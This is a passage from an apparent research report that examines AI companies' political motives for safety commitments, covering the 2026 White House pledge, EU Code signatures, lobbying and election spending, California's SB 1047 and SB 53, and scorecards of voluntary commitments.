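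Zuckerberg, who had refused the EU Code, was the pledge's chief architect. Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that the idea came from a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026) adds in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg was sitting beside Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and sent round a draft before the lunch. He told reporters it was "an accord that the whole industry could come to".

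Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues showed that a modest pledge can weaken the demand for strict rules. It is unclear whether Zuckerberg had that in mind, and in September there was little prospect of strict federal rules. Trump opposed federal legislation, and Johnson said that a consensus in Congress was "elusive". The pledge may have been a substitute for a law that was not coming, like the voluntary agreements in Lyon's model. It could also have been meant to guard against regulation under the next Congress or president.

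The administration has since added dates. On 3 December its AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

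The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, which they could not check in September, but they may still learn nothing about what the auditor finds.

### Why sign in Washington and hold back in Brussels

The table sets the two American pledges beside the EU Code.

| Company | White House, July 2023 | EU Code, 2025 | White House, September 2026 |
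|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed all three chapters | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Signed all three chapters | Attended the lunch, did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Drafted and signed |
| xAI | No model yet | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed |

Fines alone don't explain Meta's choices. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the fines under the AI Act with the White House pledge, which has no legal force. But Meta faces those fines whether or not it signs the Code, and signing would make its compliance easier to prove. Signing would also give the AI Office a detailed set of commitments against which to measure the company. The pledge adds nothing comparable, and Meta wrote its terms itself.

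xAI fits this explanation less well. It signed the EU Code's most demanding chapter, so it was not simply avoiding whatever a regulator could check. Amazon and Microsoft fit it worst of all. They signed the Code in full and then stayed out of a one-page pledge with no penalties. They may have had reasons unrelated to its cost, such as reluctance to join a rival's initiative, but companies do not sign every promise that is cheap.

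Which government is asking may matter more than what the pledge says. By September 2026 the White House could delay a model's release, and Meta and SpaceX both needed its goodwill on many other matters. Meta has now signed pledges under a Democratic president who wanted rules and a Republican president who did not, which suggests that it values good relations with whoever governs its home country. The content of the two pledges also gives some support to the prediction that companies' responses track what the officials in power want. In 2023 the companies promised work on bias and on marking AI-generated content. The four points of the 2026 pledge omit both and concentrate on hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that escape their limits. But models had become far better at hacking in the meantime, so any government might have changed the list.

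Loyalty to Washington does not explain everything either. Meta signed the EU's labelling code in July 2026, and Amazon and Microsoft had as much reason as Meta to please Trump.

Anthropic, by contrast, signed commitments under both presidents and in Brussels, and kept warning about AI while the administration treated it as an adversary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described the pledge as only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei told reporters that same day that AI carried "very real risks". A company that wanted only influence with this administration would probably have said less. Signing required little of Anthropic, so the signatures are weak evidence of conviction. The continued warnings are somewhat better evidence, though they might also have helped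 the company with customers, staff or a future government.

Public alarm had grown since the companies decided whether to sign the EU Code. Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and the pledge's clause on hacking relates almost directly to that summer's incidents. Alarm helps explain why there was a pledge at all in September 2026, under a president who had cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he feared slowing the industry. But it does not explain why Meta signed the pledge and not the EU Code. The Code has been open for signature throughout, so if fear of public opinion were enough, Meta could have signed it that autumn too.

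Meta's decisions are therefore best explained by both how burdensome a commitment is and which government requests it. Meta signs when the White House asks for something that nobody will enforce. This explanation is based on only two signatures, though, and the labelling code does not fit it. The comparison would be much stronger if Washington asked for something burdensome. It came closest in June, when it put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI, but there is no record of how Meta or xAI would have responded to the same demand.

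## Lobbying money and positions on bills

American companies must report every quarter how much they spend lobbying the federal government and which subjects they raise. These reports offer a measure of policy ambition that is independent of the pledges or codes a company signs. If policy ambition leads companies to protect their credibility on safety, the biggest spenders should be among the most willing to accept outside demands.

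### What the companies spend

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Most figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), both by Issue One, a bipartisan political reform group. Anthropic's 2025 total is from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). For the first quarter of 2026, the figures for Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI are from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the other three are from The Tech Oversight Project's *$653 million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists*. The xAI figures are for X, the social network xAI bought in 2025.

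| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.62 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 2.6 | about 3 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| X | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Other counts are lower for Google and Microsoft. Axios lists $3.57 million for Google in the second quarter, and the counts differ because Alphabet also files through subsidiaries.

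Meta spent more than eight times as much as Anthropic on lobbying in 2025, but less than four times as much in the first half of 2026. By the second quarter, Anthropic was outspending Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Meta still spent the most of any large technology firm in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

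The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, puts combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). The 23% rise implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports for those months add up to only $4.4 million. POGO evidently counts spending that is not in the table, so its growth rates are more useful here than its total, which does not belong in the table.

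Meta also spends heavily on lobbying in Brussels. In 2025 it declared a yearly budget of about €10 million in the EU's Transparency Register, compared with about €7 million for Microsoft.

These sums do not predict which companies signed the EU's Code of Practice. Meta spent the most and refused to sign. xAI, whose sister company X spent the least, signed one of the code's three chapters, and the four companies in between signed all three. Amazon also signed all three. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Amazon spent $17.89 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any company in the table except Meta.

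### Why spending is a poor measure of ambition

Much of the money has nothing to do with AI safety. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's lobbyists concentrated on children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, among other issues. A company reports one total for all its subjects, and Henshall (2024) noted in TIME that nobody knows how much of it goes to AI. The sums are also tiny for Meta. The $7.1 million it spent in the first quarter was about 0.013% of its revenue for that quarter, so it could spend that much on a law it hardly cared about.

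A company may also lobby because officials are already hurting it. During its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic lobbied lawmakers on defence procurement, "supply chain risk" and acceptable-use policy, which were all part of the dispute. In the next quarter, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of its models, Anthropic lobbied on export controls and met officials from Commerce, the Treasury and the White House. Some of this spending therefore reflects regulatory exposure rather than policy ambition. The dispute cannot explain all of it, though, because Anthropic had increased its lobbying in every quarter but one since the end of 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

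Lobbying reports list subjects but not positions. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. A company that reports lobbying on "AI safety standards" might therefore be supporting one bill and trying to defeat another. Counts of lobbyists don't show positions either. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI in 2025, and some of them were working against the developers. Bloomberg Government names the Recording Industry Association of America, which paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year, among the groups with the most to lose from widespread AI.

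### Election money in 2026

Election spending shows more clearly what a donor wants, because the groups that receive the money support particular candidates. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors, ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the donors.

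These donors are split over AI regulation. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm back Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants one light set of national rules in place of state laws. Anthropic has given $40 million to a rival group, Public First Action, half of it in late July (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, New York Post). Public First Action supports candidates who want government oversight of AI. The $40 million is about six times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying from January 2025 to June 2026.

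Most of the money may well go towards opposing regulation, but Anthropic's gifts show that not all of it does. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

The two camps opposed each other over Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, when he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Earle reports that groups affiliated with Anthropic spent $10 million supporting him, while Leading the Future attacked him. He lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. Other legislators may conclude that sponsoring an AI safety bill is risky, even though the result does not show that the attacks decided the race.

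In 2025, Meta set up its own super PACs to support state candidates who favour lighter rules for AI, including one for California alone. Lobbying reports can badly understate a company's political influence. X spent $720,000 on federal lobbying in 2025, which ranks it last among the companies, even though its owner, Musk, is perhaps the best connected. He had spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help elect Trump.

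Money spent this way can buy influence without any credibility on safety. Issue One says that the White House appointed Zuckerberg to its council of AI advisers hours after juries in California and New Mexico had found Meta negligent in cases about harm to children. It also says that the White House intervened to spare him and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. Issue One campaigns against this kind of access and describes it in strong terms. If its account is right, these officials moved closer to a company in disgrace, which is the opposite of what one would expect from McDonnell and Werner's study of boycotts.

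### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Companies' positions on California's two main AI safety bills are easier to compare than their lobbying budgets because the companies put their positions in writing. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

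Google and Meta wrote to oppose the bill. Meta mainly objected that it would make developers liable for what other people did with openly released models, which would discourage them from releasing any. OpenAI objected in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August. It argued that Congress should regulate the most capable models, because they affect national security, and that a state law could drive engineers and start-ups out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill in its letter. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, also opposed the bill.

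In July Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators changed it. It wanted the state to punish developers whose carelessness had caused a disaster, rather than enforce detailed standards beforehand, and it wanted legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models. In August they dropped the agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The developer friendliest to the bill had therefore also helped to weaken it. A supporter of regulation might say that Anthropic made a clumsy bill workable, while a sceptic might say that it removed the part it would have found hardest to accept.

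Musk surprised people by posting that California should probably pass the bill. Although this was a personal statement rather than a company letter, it makes xAI's later conduct a little less puzzling. In 2025 xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU Code and objected to the copyright chapter. It has since asked a federal judge to block a different California law, on disclosing data used to develop AI, according to MLex's *xAI seeks injunction against California AI data disclosure law*. xAI seems to object less to safety rules than to rules about its data.

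SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is much less strict. It neither requires developers to be able to shut a model down nor makes them liable for a catastrophe as such. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, saying the bill would write into law what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a small part of this request. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's own if the federal standard is at least as strict. Signing the EU Code does not count as compliance.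 Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom had signed it.

OpenAI's request adds a domestic motive for signing the EU Code. A company that expected American states to accept its signature in place of their own requirements could sign to avoid those requirements. This was probably not OpenAI's main reason, since it had already promised to sign before it wrote to Newsom.

A developer can oppose a bill through a trade association while saying nothing about it publicly, or even while saying something friendly. *The United States*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinationals, describes the last days of California's 2025 session, when legislators were considering AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions. One observer counted about a hundred people lobbying in the Capitol rotunda and thought half of them were there just to defeat that bill. Trade associations and other industry-funded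 groups worked alongside the companies' own lobbyists.

### New York, Illinois and federal preemption

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's RAISE Act when Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and both also asked for a national law. They gave up little by welcoming it, since Hochul had agreed with legislators to bring it close to SB 53, which would bind them from January 2026 anyway. At the same time, a super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding had set out to defeat the Act's sponsor. OpenAI can fairly reply that Brockman gives in a personal capacity, but an official trying to learn OpenAI's real view of state regulation would have had good reason to be confused.

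Support for Illinois's SB 315 would be stronger evidence of a company's intentions. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California had dropped this requirement from SB 53. By backing an audit rule, a company accepts less control over what outsiders learn than it would have under a publication rule, which lets it write the document itself.

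The dispute over federal preemption is mostly about what would replace the state laws. In spring 2025, according to Issue One, large technology companies pushed for a provision in Trump's budget bill. It would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without setting any national safety rules. Amodei publicly opposed it and asked for a national transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the provision by a vote of 99 to 1.

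*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to state AI rules as a patchwork. The complaint has some merit, because a developer that trains one model for the whole country gains nothing from fifty different reporting forms. But a company can make the same complaint whether it wants one good national law or no law at all. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint asks for preemption but would write recent and pending state laws into national law, whereas the 2025 provision included no national rules to replace the state ones. To interpret a company's support for "a federal standard", readers need to know whether it would still support preemption if the national law were as strict as California's.

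In December 2025, Trump tried to bypass Congress with an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Issue One overstates the order by describing it as a moratorium on AI regulation, and SB 53 still took effect a few weeks later.

### Two kinds of ambition

Some companies that want influence over policy seek rules that their own practices already meet, while others seek fewer rules or a national law that overrides state laws. These aims give companies different reasons to care what critics say.

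Suppose a testing programme costs $20 million a year, and one developer runs it but its rival does not. A law requiring the programme would cost the first developer nothing extra and remove its $20 million annual disadvantage. To get the law passed, the developer has to persuade legislators that the tests are practical and that it runs them. A researcher who shows that it skipped some tests weakens its best argument, so it has a strong reason to run them quickly. The rival needs legislators to believe that the tests are unnecessary or too expensive. If it starts testing in response to a critic, it helps to prove that the law is feasible, so it may do better to ignore the critic and look for allies.

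Anthropic's and Meta's records fit this account. Anthropic supported SB 53, funds candidates who favour oversight and signed the whole EU Code. Meta opposed SB 1047, funds candidates who want lighter rules and refused to sign the Code. Google and OpenAI do not fit, because both opposed SB 1047, and Google had called the EU Code too harsh, yet both signed all three chapters. xAI is in between, as its owner backed SB 1047 but also spent heavily to elect a president who wanted fewer rules. The kind of ambition therefore predicts companies' choices on the Code somewhat better than the amount of money does, but mainly because it separates Anthropic from Meta, which also differ in many other ways.

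The cost of compliance cannot explain the companies' different positions either. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks, so each already did at least some of what the law required. Of the four, only Anthropic endorsed the bill while the legislature was considering it. Perhaps the others' frameworks would have needed more work, or perhaps they expected SB 53 to lead to stricter laws later. Anthropic's leaders may also simply believe in regulation, which would explain both the company's lobbying and its response to critics without either having caused the other.

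A company's aims can also change. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reports that Altman came to Washington a few years earlier in support of broad AI regulation, but that OpenAI was now trying to avoid it. The change came as officials in Washington lost interest in regulating AI, as one would expect if companies follow the officials in power. But OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when Biden was still president, so the change of government does not fully explain the shift. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint moved partway back toward supporting regulation. Any prediction of OpenAI's conduct based on the kind of ambition it has therefore needs to specify the year.

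### What the records leave out

Federal lobbying reports cover only people who legally count as lobbyists. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for a company need not register as its lobbyists, which leaves out most chief executives. Quarterly filings would not normally show contacts such as Zuckerberg's conversation at a state dinner, which led to the White House pledge of September 2026, or Sacks's phone call, which helped stop the signing of an order in May. Company donations to President Trump's projects, such as his new ballroom, are not lobbying either. Axios suggests that these donations and super PACs may achieve more than traditional lobbying under a president who makes most AI policy himself.

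The table omits what the companies spent on lobbying in Sacramento and Albany, because state lobbying is recorded separately. Dark money groups conceal who paid them. The larger totals are also hard to compare. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted more than $190 million for technology super PACs by April, and The Tech Oversight Project cites $653 million in political donations by large technology companies. Neither number measures what AI developers spend to influence safety rules.

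Henshall reported in 2024 that many companies sounded open to regulation in public but tended to argue for permissive or voluntary rules in private. The letters on SB 1047 and SB 53 are useful because they name the changes a company wanted, which anyone can compare with the final text, but the companies knew that outsiders would read them, so the letters may differ from what the companies asked for in private.

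## What company documents, interviews and critics say about motive

Anthropic and OpenAI have both explained in writing why they want officials to trust them, and have presented safety work as a way to influence regulation, so we don't have to infer that purpose from their spending. It is harder to tell how much this aim affects their response to critics. The companies wrote these documents for governments, investors or the public, and wanted something from each audience.

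### Safety work with a political purpose

Anthropic gives the fullest explanation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it adopted in September 2023, promised stricter safeguards once a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. In a post announcing the third version, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped the first would lead its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also hoped rivals would adopt similar policies, which might "go on to inform AI laws". If a model reached a dangerous threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to act.

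Anthropic believes that the principles behind policies like its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) helped to inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, partly supports this. It counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks and describes these frameworks as a foundation for regulation. A company that wants legislators to copy its framework has a good reason to fix any breach that a critic finds.

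The same post suggests that political disappointment can weaken a commitment. Anthropic gives three reasons for restructuring the policy: its tests gave ambiguous results, the political climate was "anti-regulatory", and no company could easily carry out the strictest safeguards alone. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's detailed plans are now public goals instead of firm commitments, although the company also promises regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review of them.

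This partly fits the prediction that companies' commitments follow what officials want. But acting alone would be difficult under any government, and Anthropic did not claim that officials had asked it to relax anything. GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than retaining promises the company would not keep, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

OpenAI was more direct about what it wanted in return for cooperating on safety. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it proposed that developers who voluntarily work with the federal government on testing their models get relief from state AI laws. The offer gives OpenAI a reason to satisfy federal testers, but hardly any reason to satisfy researchers whom those testers ignore.

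The submission also appealed to national security, warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told the same officials that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. Abiri (2025), who quotes both in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that companies use such language to make oversight look unpatriotic. A developer that expects the national security appeal to succeed has less need to look careful.

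Meta and xAI have explained themselves more briefly. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, appealed to responsibility when it asked California to write open-source exceptions into SB 1047 so that "responsible developers" could release their models openly. In its statement on the EU Code, xAI mentioned its support for AI safety but not its standing with officials.

### What Anthropic told investors

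A reputation for safety may not always help a company politically. In the prospectus it made public on 26 October 2026, before selling shares, Anthropic warned that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company said it might face investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic still expects to keep speaking out on AI policy and has not promised investors that it will change course.

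The warning describes something that had already happened. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that in February President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

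For a company in this position, a reputation for caution may lower its chance of getting what it wants from officials, which would make Δq negative in the earlier inequality. But the harm comes from public advocacy and from refusing a powerful customer. Anthropic could still fix a fault that a researcher reported without antagonizing officials. The prospectus is therefore better evidence of the risks of holding political views than of the risks of answering critics.

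The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus are good evidence that the company considered political retaliation possible, but weak evidence of how likely it thought retaliation was. The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic's talk of existential risk used to have few consequences for the company and even helped its brand, whereas a prospectus carries legal liability. That liability makes the statements somewhat more reliable than a blog post, but it also encourages lawyers to list too many risks, because a company can get into trouble for hiding a risk from investors much more easily than for listing one that never materialises. The risk factors take up about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages.

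Companies also want to please investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the company presents itself as less idealistic to shareholders than to legislators, and neither version is a neutral account of its motives.

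### What policy experts said in 2024

Outsiders who deal with companies and officials can offer another view. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed them a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. These were the six most common answers:

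| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and formal lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers and shaping what they study | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models, or sharing only flattering ones | 9 |
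| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing officials through the press | 7 |

One think-tank executive said that announcements such as Anthropic's safety policy and the 2023 White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Another expert thought that companies shared examples of responsible conduct partly to show that officials had less need to intervene. Both comments support the idea that companies value safety credibility for political reasons, and Anthropic has since confirmed the executive's point in its own words.

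The experts disagreed about why a company would ask for regulation. One believed that some companies sincerely wanted to protect the public. A former congressional staffer suspected that large companies wanted the law to require what they already did, so that only their competitors would have to spend money. Others suggested that companies wanted stable rules or simply "to look good". Wei and colleagues do not try to say which motive is most common, and the 17 interviews could not establish that.

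The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, but not how far it changed any policy, and the list may have prompted some answers. The evidence is also early, because no general-purpose AI rules were in force in the United States, Britain or the EU when the interviews took place. One expert said that developers were not yet trying to keep out competitors through regulation because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer applies, since Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

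### What companies put in writing to regulators

A newer study examines documents instead of opinions. When a US agency plans a rule or asks for information, anyone can comment. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests concerning AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had annotated by hand.

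For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. The opposite would be expected if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Businesses were also no more likely than others to cite their own work. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in comments alone.

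This result is awkward for companies that call for evidence-based policy. A company trying to earn officials' trust through accurate advice should want to give them sources they can check. However, the category covers every kind of business that commented, not only AI developers, and a developer's most useful knowledge may be unpublished. Comments may also matter less than meetings. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules that found about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. A company that knows this might send a short comment and save its best evidence for a private briefing.

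### Safety as a way to avoid rules, or to obtain them

Critics accuse companies of using safety to capture regulation, but they disagree about what the companies are after. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety work helps companies avoid binding law. Their argument about evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, goes as follows:

1. Companies promise to add safeguards if an evaluation shows that a model has reached a dangerous level. The promise assumes that evaluations are rigorous enough to rely on.
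2. They tell legislators that the science of evaluation is too young to support detailed rules. OpenAI called it "nascent" in 2023, and Amodei used the same point in 2024 to argue against legislating "too prescriptively, too early".
3. They fund research to improve evaluations and support government institutes that carry them out. This makes the tests look more scientific, which strengthens the case for leaving companies' voluntary promises in place.

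If this is correct, a company that answers a critic by running a new test may be building its case against a law. The response would be real, but it would leave the public with less protection than a law might have given. Yew and Judge also cite Google, which told the EU in 2021 that techniques for protecting privacy would make it hard to give authorities direct access to certain datasets. Google was using a safeguard for users as a reason not to give regulators that access.

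Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people or that every company using them is insincere. Their account only partly fits Anthropic's later conduct. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which makes safety frameworks compulsory, and complained in its 2026 post that immature tests had weakened the case for government action. Two years earlier, it had used the same scientific problem to argue against detailed legislation. The shift could reflect a change of mind, a consistent wish for light but binding rules, or opportunism.

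In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic was spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. He also blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more generally that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from a new technology risk regulatory capture, because regulation tends over time to reflect the preferences of a concentrated industry. The danger is greater when the technology changes quickly and companies know far more than regulators.

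The strongest evidence for Sacks's view is that Anthropic supports laws close to its own practice. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points to Anthropic's move from opposing SB 1047 to endorsing the far weaker SB 53. Amodei had cautiously favoured SB 1047 once legislators amended it, but a company that wanted to burden its rivals without burdening itself would also have preferred SB 53.

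Amodei replied to the accusation a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies, that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that Anthropic would prefer a single national standard. The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but not to the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its large competitors. Most of those competitors, however, had already published frameworks and so had fairly little to add.

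Industry can influence a law without having captured policy, and most of the experts in the interview study did not think it had yet captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also warn that some accusations of capture serve the accuser's interests. Sacks could still be right, but there is reason for caution because he was a technology investor working for an administration that wanted to override state AI laws.

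Across the industry, there is more evidence of attempts to weaken rules than to obtain strict ones. Most of the same experts feared regulation that was too weak or absent, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identifies 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The three most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint in regulating. Fear of AI is not among them. Sacks's theory does not describe how AI companies usually lobby, though Anthropic could still be an exception.

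### Telling conviction from strategy

A company that sincerely fears its technology and one that wants a reputation for caution will both warn about AI, publish a framework and ask for transparency laws. Many companies probably have both motives. One expert thought that some companies' support for regulation was genuine, but that people with more selfish aims could exploit it.

Many public statements reveal little about a company's motives because sincere and strategic companies would be about equally likely to make them. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that a company acts from conviction or purely from strategy. If a sincere company would warn about AI 95% of the time and a strategic one 90% of the time, hearing the warning raises the probability of conviction only from 50% to about 51%. Support for a rule that would cost the company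 more than its rivals is stronger evidence. If 40% of sincere companies but only 5% of strategic ones would support such a rule, seeing the company do so raises the probability from 50% to about 89%. If the company does not support it, the probability falls to about 39%, since many sincere companies would hesitate too.

Anthropic's business plan may offer a useful test of its motives. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it does not succeed. He also reads the prospectus as saying that the steps Anthropic calls "Pacing the Frontier", except for embedding outside evaluators, must apply to the whole industry. A binding limit on using AI to develop AI would therefore restrict the core of Anthropic's own plan. If Anthropic campaigned hard for such a limit while it was ahead in that work, the campaign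 would be hard to explain as a wish to burden competitors, but if it supported the limit only after falling behind, that would look much more like strategy.

The dispute with the Pentagon is the closest thing so far to a test of motive in which the company stood to lose money. Anthropic refused the military's terms and lost federal business, while a company that cared only about influence with the Trump administration would probably have accepted them. The refusal does not prove conviction, because Anthropic may have expected its staff or other customers to reward it. The dispute also concerned how the military could use the models rather than a critic's complaint about safety practices.

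The most informative way to study why a company responds to criticism would be to compare two criticisms that are similarly serious and take similar resources to address, but only one of which interests officials. A company acting from conviction should address both, while one protecting its influence should address the one officials have noticed and leave the other until they notice it too.

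## Scorecards of whether companies keep their commitments

Several groups of researchers have graded AI companies against lists of good practice, some of which governments helped write. If political motives make companies careful, the companies with the most at stake politically should score higher, and all companies should score better on practices that outsiders can see than on those they can't. The grades give some support to both predictions, but most are based on documents that the companies published themselves.

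### Grading the 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded the 16 companies that signed President Biden's voluntary commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Some of the eight commitments are vague, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase taken word for word from the original text. For example, they split the commitment to protect model weights into three indicators, which cover whether the company has cybersecurity for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

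A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

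The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced models. IBM scored highest among the other companies, with 53%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

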